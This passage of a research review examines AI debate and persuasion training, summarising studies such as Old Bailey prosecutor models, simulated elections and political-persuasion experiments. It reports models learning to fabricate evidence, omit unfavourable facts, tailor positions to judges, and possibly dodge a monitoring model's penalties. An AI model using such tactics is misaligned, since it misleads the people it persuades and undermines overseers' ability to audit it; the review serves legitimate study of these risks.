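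Combining verdicts helped people more than models. When the researchers pooled human judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion did not raise it further. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (25.8% of the time versus 17.7%). A developer who hopes a panel will correct one judge's bias would do better to count the votes of different models than to have copies of one model discuss the question.

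### Correcting a judge and pleasing one

The evidence that debate can correct people on disputed facts comes from two experiments with similar results, each with a flaw that probably exaggerates the benefit. In both, the debater on the correct side could offer facts that the judge lacked. On Carro and colleagues' moral questions, neither side had a decisive fact to reveal, and the judge usually gave the same answer whoever argued for it. Debate may still help with the factual parts of a value question, such as how far a car ban would reduce traffic, but there is no similar evidence that it improves a judge's view of how much quiet streets matter.

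The evidence that models tailor their position to the judge is more consistent, since all four models did it in both formats. It is also narrower, because the models had instructions to persuade and an explicit description of the judge. Conditions are similar in debate training, where the reward replaces the instructions and past verdicts replace the description.

Debate corrects a mistaken judge only if someone argues against the mistake, and a debater that can choose the judge's side has little reason to do so. Developers who want debate to correct judges should therefore assign the sides, even though this forces some debaters to defend claims they would otherwise reject.

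Debaters who are assigned a side can still tailor their arguments to the judge, which can be legitimate. A debater may tell a parent about safer walks to school and a shopkeeper about deliveries, and both may learn something relevant. The tailoring becomes selective use of evidence if the debater never tells the shopkeeper that takings fell in five of the eight cities. A developer could check for this by having a debater argue the same side twice, with opposite descriptions of the judge, and comparing which facts it omits. A change of examples would be unremarkable, but a debater that omits the unfavourable figures only for the judge who would care about them is misusing what it has learned about that judge.

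## A prosecutor model trained to persuade a juror

The debaters who tailored their positions to a judge had no training in debate. To see what a reward for persuasion adds, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to persuade a juror as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. Nobody can establish whether the defendants were guilty, so the reward depended on the juror's opinion, as it would on a contested question. The experiment therefore includes the training that the missing test requires, but it has no opposing debater, and the juror is another language model.

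### The game and the reward

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had split each transcript into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's account of finding stolen clothes under a bed, and defined the players' interests. The court does best when its verdict is correct, but the prosecution does best when the court convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

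Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors on 1,121 of these cases and tested them on another 100. The prosecutor reads the charge and the full list of evidence, while the juror reads only the charge. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor makes a speech and the juror replies with its reasons, a provisional verdict and a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

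final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score.

The format score encourages the model to put its reasoning and its speech in the right places. The juror's initial belief is fixed in advance, so apart from format, attempts at the same case differ in score only because of the juror's final belief.

The prosecutor can gain at most 0.5 with a neutral juror, which starts at 0.5, and at most 0.9 with a stubborn juror, which starts at 0.1. The stubborn juror is instructed to discount vague or merely rhetorical arguments and insist on specific, corroborated proof.

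The prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was "always true", so the juror had no reason to doubt an invented witness. The juror also had no list of the evidence to check.

An auditor does have the list, which is why Wei and colleagues chose the Old Bailey cases. They count a claim as fabricated if it asserts a specific, checkable fact, such as a named person, a document or a date, that appears in neither the evidence nor the charge. They don't count far-fetched inferences, and they classify distortions of real items separately, as misrepresentation.

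### What the prosecutors learned

The prosecutors were the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3, and the juror was a 35-billion-parameter model from the same family. Over 100 training steps, the average change in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. After training, both prosecutors moved a juror who started out 10% sure of guilt to about 96%, on average.

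The prosecutors fabricated more as they became more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, they made about one fabricated claim per trial at the start of training and more than six by the end. After training, almost all of the smaller model's conversations with the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of those with the neutral juror. In one theft case, the smaller model invented a written confession and video footage from a pub, although the trial must have taken place before 1914.

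The stubborn juror may have drawn more fabrication because the prosecutor had more belief to gain. The juror's demands probably also contributed. In the theft case, it said after the first speech that it had seen no confession and no eyewitness to the theft, and the prosecutor produced the confession in its next speech. Michael and colleagues had noted in feedback sessions that a judge facing a lone consultant should push for plenty of evidence, because nobody else will supply it. That was good advice when software marked the genuine quotations. Without such a check, a judge who asks for harder proof also tells the speaker what to invent. If a developer instructs a judge to ignore frightening stories and insist on documents, the debater could learn to fabricate them.

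After the courtroom training, both prosecutor models also fabricated substantially more claims in two roles they had not trained for, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one role, the model was a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, with a list of up to five features such as a garage or a garden. In the other, it was a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. The nutrition result is weaker because its 28 scenarios are all combinations of the same five facts. In both roles the model still had instructions to persuade someone, so neither closely resembles an ordinary conversation with a user.

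### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' tactics into 42 kinds, extending an existing list, and classed 11 as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts, and seven put improper pressure on the juror, for example by misstating the burden of proof or speaking with the authority of the court.

To see which tactics the reward favoured, they collected 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, in which two models each argued 100 cases under 44 different prompts. Forty-two of the prompts told the prosecutor to use a single tactic, one gave it the whole list but forbade the misaligned tactics, and one didn't mention tactics.

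Any tactic looks effective in a case with strong evidence, so a simple correlation between a tactic and the juror's final belief would mislead. Wei and colleagues removed the average effects of the case and of the prompt and model from both the juror's final belief and the variable recording whether the tactic appeared, then correlated what was left. A positive result means that when the tactic was present, the juror tended to end up more convinced than was usual for that case, prompt and model.

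Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's belief and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training increased these tactics most. But logical appeals and anchoring, which sets an early reference point for what follows, also had positive correlations. Sound and unsound persuasion were both rewarded, as the selection argument requires. Wei and colleagues suggest that training then favours whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to find, and an invented confession, like a frightening story, would help in almost any case.

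The correlations don't prove that the tactics caused the change in belief. A prosecutor that sees the juror is already 80% convinced may become bolder in the last round, so the juror's belief could lead to pressure as well as result from it. Comparing the juror's average belief under each single-tactic prompt would give better evidence of causation, though only for tactics that the models used when told to.

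How the tactics are classified also matters. Wei and colleagues report that training raised the number of different misaligned tactics per game by more than 25%, but one of these tactics is telling the juror which verdict to reach. Human prosecutors do that in closing speeches, and it hardly bypasses anyone's reasoning. Meanwhile, the 31 tactics classed as aligned include appeals to guilt and fear, artificial time pressure and playing to the listener's existing beliefs, several of which El-Sayed and colleagues would treat as manipulative. The count of fabricated claims is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on this classification.

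The list leaves out selective use of evidence, since choosing what to reveal is part of the game. Most of the data needed to study it already exist. The auditing model records which items of evidence each prosecutor used, and Cheng and colleagues had a model rate how strongly each item supports or contradicts guilt. Combining the two would show whether training made prosecutors more likely to leave out evidence that favours the defendant.

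### Lying and failing to notice

A prosecutor that invents a witness may know that the witness is not in the evidence, or it may have lost track of what the evidence contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell them apart, they took 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor at the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each claim was a fact about the case. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the conversation up to the fabrication, and the judge then interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully.

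Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications became more blatant. But later versions of the models were worse at recognising the same claims as false, and all versions made more mistakes when put back in the prosecutor's role. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes fabricate without noticing.

This evidence has two gaps. A prosecutor that answers the judge's question falsely might be keeping up a lie rather than making an honest mistake. Also, every claim in this test was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would show the same decline. Asking about true claims as well would have exposed such a bias.

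A later experiment suggests that failing to notice fabrications was not the main cause. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors extra training in telling genuine evidence from fabrications, including genuine items with one detail altered. The prosecutors became almost perfect at this, but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. They could recognise a fabrication when asked about it, but still fabricated when they wrote speeches.

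An invented confession misleads the juror whether the debater is lying or has lost track of the record. The distinction matters more to a developer who hopes to catch a dishonest debater by asking it whether its claims are true, because a debater that has lost track of the record could affirm a false claim without lying.

### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Before any reinforcement learning, a prompt that listed the permitted and forbidden tactics reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Wei and colleagues got larger reductions by fine-tuning each model on 614 conversations in which the auditor had found no misaligned tactic. Conversations from the model itself led to reductions of 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger one. Conversations from GPT-5.4-mini led to a reduction of 45.1% for the smaller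 model but only 16.4% for the larger one.

Most of this progress disappeared once training rewarded belief change again, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept some advantage. In one conversation, the prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its private reasoning and promised to avoid them, then relied on an invented letter in its speech. Kenton and colleagues' critic had likewise stopped following its instruction to be honest when the reward favoured objections.

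Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic that the auditor found in a conversation. Suppose an honest prosecutor can bring the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.4, for a reward of 0.3 before the format term. A prosecutor that reaches 0.9 by using three kinds of misaligned tactic gets 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which is less than the honest prosecutor gets. If it reached 0.9 with only one kind, such as fabrication, it would get 0.5, which is still more than the honest prosecutor gets.

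The table gives the results after 200 steps of training with the guidance prompt and the penalty.

| Preparation | Misaligned tactics, smaller model | Misaligned tactics, larger model | Belief shift, smaller model | Belief shift, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Without penalties or guidance, the belief shift had grown by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so making the prosecutors more honest greatly reduced their gains in persuasiveness. They still became more persuasive, and with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, their balance of persuasion and misconduct was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The remedies had similar effects on a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor and when the juror was a model from another developer,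 DeepSeek.

The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts, perhaps partly because each kind of tactic is penalized only once per conversation, by 0.3. A prosecutor that has already invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove that exemption.

The same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the improvement. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to avoid wording that this model flags while continuing to mislead. Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the model's labels on 30 conversations. Half of the checkpoints in that sample had been trained with penalties. The students agreed with the model 95% of the time (κ = 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests the labels are generally reliable, but the students could already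 see the labels they were reviewing, and 30 conversations are too few to rule out a modest amount of evasion.

The penalty also does not cover omissions. Wei and colleagues print two speeches by a penalised prosecutor in the same theft case. The speeches contain neither the invented confession nor the video, but they leave out testimony from a defendant's wife that she had carried the missing bag into her own room. The juror moved from 0.1 to 0.82 and voted to convict.

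### What an opponent would change

The experiment resembles consultancy more than debate because the prosecutor had no opponent, which probably made fabrication more effective. A defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could point out that it contains no confession, and that one reply might be enough. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on programming and logic problems, most of the benefit of having a critic came from its opening statement, and later rebuttals made no difference.

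However, those judges could examine the disputed solution themselves. The Old Bailey juror would hear one side describe a confession and the other deny that it existed, after being assured that revealed evidence is always true. The defence could also invent an alibi. An opponent could remove the advantage of fabrication only if the juror had access to the list, or had software that marks genuine items, as in the reading experiments.

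*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested how often an opposing argument changes a model judge's verdict, using 15 legal appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Twenty model configurations first decided each case from the facts alone, and then again after reading an argument for the other side. Twelve changed their verdict in at least 70% of these trials. The strongest models switched much less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7 to 11% of trials.

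Advocates are still rewarded for being persuasive when they face an opponent. When the judges heard advocates for both sides, the most persuasive advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials against the least persuasive one, depending on the judge, even though each argued both sides of the cases equally often.

A small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning had the lowest of these figures, but it was judging partly at random, since reversing the order of the parties changed 58% of its verdicts. A debater trained on such a judge would learn less about manipulation than the prosecutor learned from the lone juror, but also less about good argument.

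### What a human juror would change

A juror model can reward different tactics from those that work on people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. In the test, 3,016 successful replies were paired with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. The models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have changed that person's mind. Their judgments agreed only slightly with those of the real posters (κ between 0.08 and 0.18). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or authoritative sources.

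The prosecutors' inventions fit that bias, since the published examples feature documents, bank records and expert witnesses. A prosecutor trained on people's verdicts might have relied more on emotion and learned a more confident tone, which was associated with success for human authors but not for models. People would presumably have been harder to fool with video footage from before 1914, but they too would struggle to spot a plausible invented witness without the evidence in front of them.

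The check with the DeepSeek juror can't settle this, because Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. The gap between models and people did not differ measurably among posts about facts, values and policies, so it is probably no smaller on questions of value than on questions of fact.

The order of genuine evidence also affects model jurors' verdicts. Cheng and colleagues presented the same items with either the most or the least incriminating first. All six models they tested convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when instructed to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. A prosecutor model could learn to exploit this without saying anything false, and an audit for fabrication would miss it.

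Cheng and colleagues also trained prosecutors on these cases, with jurors that followed several rules for changing their minds. From their case studies, they attribute the gains to clearer causal links, anticipated objections and more careful use of weak evidence, all of which would be welcome in a debater. The contrast with Wei and colleagues' findings may come from the training and from what each group looked for. Only a systematic comparison with the record could distinguish between these explanations.

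### Contested questions without a closed record

The prosecutors' conduct was unusually easy to measure and punish because their claims could be checked against a list of evidence. In the car ban debate, however, a claim that is missing from the file of eight cities may still be true. A debater could cite a real study of a ninth city, and an auditor who called it a fabrication would penalise the debater for useful knowledge. The auditor would have to look up each outside claim, which is possible for a published study but not for an anecdote about an unnamed shopkeeper.

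A developer could restrict debaters to an agreed file. Most of Wei and colleagues' remedies could then be used for the factual parts of a contested question, but the debaters couldn't use anything the file's compilers had overlooked. If the debaters may draw on anything they know, the developer would probably have to rely on guidance and demonstrations, whose effects wore off when the reward didn't change.

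The amount of fabrication in these trials is therefore a poor predictor of how much debate training would produce. An informed opponent and a juror who knew that speakers can lie should both reduce it, and Wei and colleagues haven't tested whether much larger models respond to the reward similarly. The same isn't true of selective evidence, because the juror already knew that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, and neither the reward nor the penalties gave the prosecutor any reason to reveal the rest.

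## Models trained to win votes and change political opinions

The Old Bailey prosecutors argued before a model juror about trials from more than a century ago. Three other studies are closer to present-day politics. One trained models to win simulated elections, and two measured how much models could change people's opinions on public policy. Those two give some idea of what a debater would learn if it were rewarded based on people's verdicts. None of the three studies let an opponent answer the speaker.

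### Winning simulated elections

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to sell products, win elections and attract likes on social media. In the election contest, each model read the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote a one-paragraph campaign statement. Twenty simulated voters then compared two statements and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played every voter, imitating a character assigned to that voter. The paper's two printed examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

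For each of 1,024 candidates, the model wrote two statements. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou kept the statement that more voters preferred and trained the model to imitate it, along with the private reasoning that led to it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each voter thought of the two statements. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 other candidates.

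| Model and training method | Win rate against its untrained version | "Disinformation" before and after | "Populism" before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

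El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. But the gain in votes comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the other two figures come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, a combination that gained only 2.4 points. The increases are also relative to low starting rates, so Qwen's 22.3% amounts to about 13 more statements in 1,024. That difference has a standard error of roughly 1.1 percentage points, so on its own it could be chance. All four disinformation rates rose, which makes chance less likely, although each model's two results share a baseline.

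Small increases are what one would expect from such light training. Suppose a share *p* of statements contain a certain feature, and that they beat statements without it with probability *w*. When the model writes two statements and keeps the winner, the winner has the feature with probability

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

If the trained model reproduced the winners' mix exactly, Qwen's increase in disinformation would imply a *w* of about 62%, and its increase in populism about 58%. A second round of training with the same advantage would raise disinformation to about 8.5%. El and Zou trained for one round, so their results are weak evidence of where a long run would end.

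GPT-4o labelled the statements for disinformation and populism, using criteria cruder than those names suggest. A statement counted as disinformation if it included any number or quantitative claim missing from the biography. A correct unemployment figure from the model's memory would count, but an invented endorsement would not. A statement counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", even if they reflected the biography. One biography that El and Zou print already includes a promise to challenge the way things are done in Washington, so a faithful statement for that candidate might well sound populist.

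Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 statements for each label. Only ten of each 20 were statements that GPT-4o had not flagged, which is too few to reveal an error rate of a few per cent. An error rate of that size would be enough to account for the whole increase in disinformation.

El and Zou instructed the model to "stay faithful to the biography" while making it as compelling as possible. After training, about 93% of the statements still contained no new figures. El and Zou stress that misconduct increased despite the instruction, and in these runs it did. But every run included the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much the instruction helped.

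They repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more votes, and populist language rose by an average of 19.3% relative to its starting rate. Disinformation did not change on average, so the finding about populism is more robust than the one about disinformation. Results also varied between models in the social media contest, where text feedback raised the share of posts with invented figures from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

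El and Zou tested only the product descriptions on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices. That is close to the 55.9% among simulated customers, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the more populist campaign statements.

The contest also had no rebuttals, which are supposed to keep debaters honest. Voters read two statements and voted without seeing a biography or a reply. During training, both statements promoted the same candidate, although the prompt presented them as coming from rivals. An opponent with the biography could have pointed out an invented figure, and the statement might then have lost. Arnesen and colleagues let the debate continue before the judge scored a speech, so a claim that was easy to refute could reduce the debater's reward.

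### Choosing replies that change people's minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants were 42,357 different adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The effects below are differences in points on that scale.

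To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and this reward model chose the one to send. Khan and colleagues had selected debaters' arguments in much the same way, but their criterion was a language model's opinion rather than changes in people's opinions. Neither method changed the weights of the model that wrote the arguments.

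Two open Llama models had an effect of 7.3 points without the reward model, which added 2.3 points. With it, the smaller Llama model, which has eight billion parameters, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike, which left it less to choose from.

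Instructions mattered about as much. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 2.3 points more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Giving the model details such as the listener's politics and initial opinion added just 0.4 points. On these issues, a debater would gain little from tailoring its wording to a listener, so such tailoring is less of a worry than Carro and colleagues' experiment on choosing sides might suggest.

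Appeals to feelings and values did worse than expected. Telling the model to use stories was less effective than telling it to give information, and telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did significantly worse than the basic prompt. If these results carried over to debates about the car ban, training on people's verdicts would favour shop takings and pollution figures over the story about the girl on the bicycle. The researchers caution that such appeals may be less effective when they come from a language model.

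### More claims and lower accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
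|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Newer version of GPT-4o compared with the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Training on political persuasion does not always reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell when the selection criterion was persuasion itself, but it rose in the imitation condition, where the Llama models learned to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Those models did not become more persuasive.

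False claims might have caused the gains in persuasion, or they might have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. This is a weak test, because the instruction barely changed how much the model fabricated. They also found more broadly that, across all the conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

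The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They produced 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16%. A listener therefore heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with roughly 5 and 1 in the average conversation. Fabrication seems to have worked better in the prosecutor experiment, where the juror had no reason to doubt it.

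The number of claims doesn't fully explain what the reward model selected. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained. The true contribution could be larger, because the first few claims in a conversation may matter more than later ones. If it isn't, the reward model was also selecting for some quality other than the number of claims. A developer could compare the chosen replies with the rejected ones to find out whether that quality was clearer argument or something less desirable.

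*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a model's weights before testing it on people. Participants read texts that successive versions of the model had written on ten divisive political issues. The last version was also trained on pairs of more and less persuasive texts. But all the versions were first fine-tuned on conspiracy material, so the experiment can't isolate the effect persuasion training would have on an ordinary model. It also didn't include an opponent.

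### Language models and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of commercial language models with that of 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes.

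The debaters and the models held separate text conversations with members of the public and never debated each other. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models had no special training in persuasion, but they had instructions to use the information-heavy strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the models moved them 4.6 points further (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

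In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. They could practise against the model, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the model would have said at any point. They improved by a statistically insignificant 1.0 point, and the models remained 4.1 points ahead.

The researchers also limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. An unconstrained model sent an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to +1.6).

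This suggests that the models' advantage came from how much they could say. They kept their knowledge and instructions, but the number of checkable claims they made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood. Across 13 groups of speakers, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

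This explanation has two gaps. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that sent long messages slowly would have kept its lead. The coached debaters also did better than their number of claims would predict. They made 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation than before coaching, which implies a total of about 4.6. The constrained models made more than twice as many claims but only matched the coached debaters.

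Cutting the models' claims from 37 to 12 lowered their effect by 4.2 points. If equal proportional cuts always had equal effects, going from 12 claims to the human debaters' 4.6 would lower it by roughly another 3.6 points, so the debaters should have trailed the constrained models by that much. The number of claims may explain why unconstrained models beat constrained ones, but each claim evidently had more effect when human debaters made it.

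Research on conspiracy beliefs also suggests that length alone isn't decisive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Asking it to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening its effect. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, about 7 points less than in the standard conversations. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the models' messages were shortened by more than four-fifths, so the two findings are compatible if the most useful facts fit into about half the usual length.

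Techniques that change opinions may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured outcomes such as signing real petitions and donating to charity, and found no evidence of a correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. Eight strategies aimed at behaviour each changed it more than the strategy that was best at changing attitudes. The skills a debater learns would therefore depend on whether the judge's verdict is more like an expressed opinion or a commitment to act.

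### Whether dense factual argument is manipulation

Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, giving someone relevant facts is rational persuasion. Thirty-seven claims about a car ban could help the public or mislead it, depending on whether they are true and relevant and how the speaker chose them.

| Kind of argument | Example from the car ban debate | Likely effect on the listener | Can the existing data identify it? |
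|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Shop takings rose in three cities and fell in five | A better-informed opinion | No, because nobody measured omissions |
| Accurate but one-sided | Takings rose in these three cities | Too much confidence, unless the listener allows for the selection | No, because each claim passes the fact-check |
| Inaccurate | Takings rose in all eight cities | A false belief | Yes, within the limits of the fact-checking |

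One-sided evidence can be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a listener thinks bans are equally likely to raise takings in 75% of cities or in 40%. Rises in three randomly chosen cities are 6.6 times as likely if the 75% figure is right (0.75³ / 0.4³), so the listener should become 87% confident in it. But a debater who can pick from eight cities needs only three rises among them. The chance of finding at least three is 99.6% if the 75% figure is right and 68% if the 40% figure is. Being able to cite three rises is then only 1.45 times as likely under the 75% figure, and should leave the listener just 59% confident in it.

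All the models in these experiments had instructions to argue for one side, so most of their accurate claims were probably one-sided to some degree. Listeners may have allowed for this, since a partner who keeps arguing for one position is easy to recognise as an advocate, but the data don't show how much they did.

When fact-checks separated accurate from inaccurate claims in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. A reward based on such listeners' judgements would hardly penalise false claims, so a debater would have little reason to check its facts.

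Whether using many claims is manipulative depends on why it persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons, which they can't distinguish with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. If the claims are true and fairly chosen, both are good reasons to change one's mind. The third possibility is that listeners treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. An advocate who can write fast enough can produce a long list for either side of the car ban, so padding the list would exploit this mental shortcut.

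Long, rapid messages might also leave people too little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to fade faster. When they contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the models as for the humans, which is some evidence against the idea that the models had merely overwhelmed people.

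A further experiment could distinguish the effects of complete and one-sided argument. One group would read accurate claims about other cities' car bans, drawn at random. A second group would read the same number of accurate claims, chosen to favour the ban. Both groups would give their opinion, then see the full record and give their opinion again. If the second group changed its mind much more, the selection had misled it. A third group could read the random claims padded with true but irrelevant ones. If this group was persuaded more than the first, the difference would come from the length of the list.

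The 2026 results suggest that word limits, which Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues used with model judges, would also restrain a debater before human judges. Without limits, an opponent would struggle to answer 37 claims, since showing that a figure is wrong usually takes longer than stating it. A word limit leaves each side room for only a few claims, so the debater gains more from choosing those that make its case look strongest.

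## Whether the skills carry over to conversations with users

A user who asks an assistant about the proposed car ban differs from a judge in debate training. The user didn't supply the training reward, may ask about a topic that training never covered, and hears from no opponent. Most training judges are models, while the user is a person who hasn't asked to be persuaded. A skill learned in debate could carry over despite some of these differences but not others.

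Some uses of a model don't involve all five. If a campaign instructs a debate-trained model to win support for the ban, the model doesn't have to start persuading on its own initiative. It has also already argued before human judges if its developer trained it on people's verdicts.

### Being able to manipulate and being inclined to

Efficacy is how far a model changes people's beliefs or actions, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. Training can raise one without the other. Suppose a model gives a lopsided account of the car ban in 2% of its answers to neutral questions and in 60% of its answers when a campaign asks it to win votes. Training could make those accounts twice as convincing without changing either percentage. A developer who tested only neutral questions might conclude that the model was harmless, although anyone who can write its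 instructions can have it use the skill.

A habit can also persist with users without persuading them. For example, a critic might keep writing in capital letters, which only annoys them. A new judge, a human listener or the lack of an opponent mainly changes how well a tactic works, while persuasion that nobody requested depends on the model's propensity to persuade.

### New judges

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to shift a listener's stance on claims taken from debate websites and similar collections. The listener, a larger Llama model, chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward depended on how far that choice favoured the persuader's side, regardless of whether the claim was true, and no opponent argued the other side. Cheng and You then tested the trained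 persuader on two listener models from other developers.

The table shows the average movement on the seven-point scale after three rounds of conversation. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Listener | Untrained persuader | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral (new) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen (new) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

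The gain with Mistral was larger than with the training listener, but Mistral was easily swayed even by the untrained persuader. The gain with Qwen was well under half as large. On claims from one online forum, the trained versions were slightly less persuasive to Qwen than the untrained one. Cheng and You conclude that the persuader didn't learn only to exploit its training listener, and the results support that modest claim.

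They also report that training made messages more informative and better calibrated, which would be good to carry over. But the reward did not distinguish better-informed messages from more misleading ones, so the gains alone don't show which kind persuaded the new listeners.

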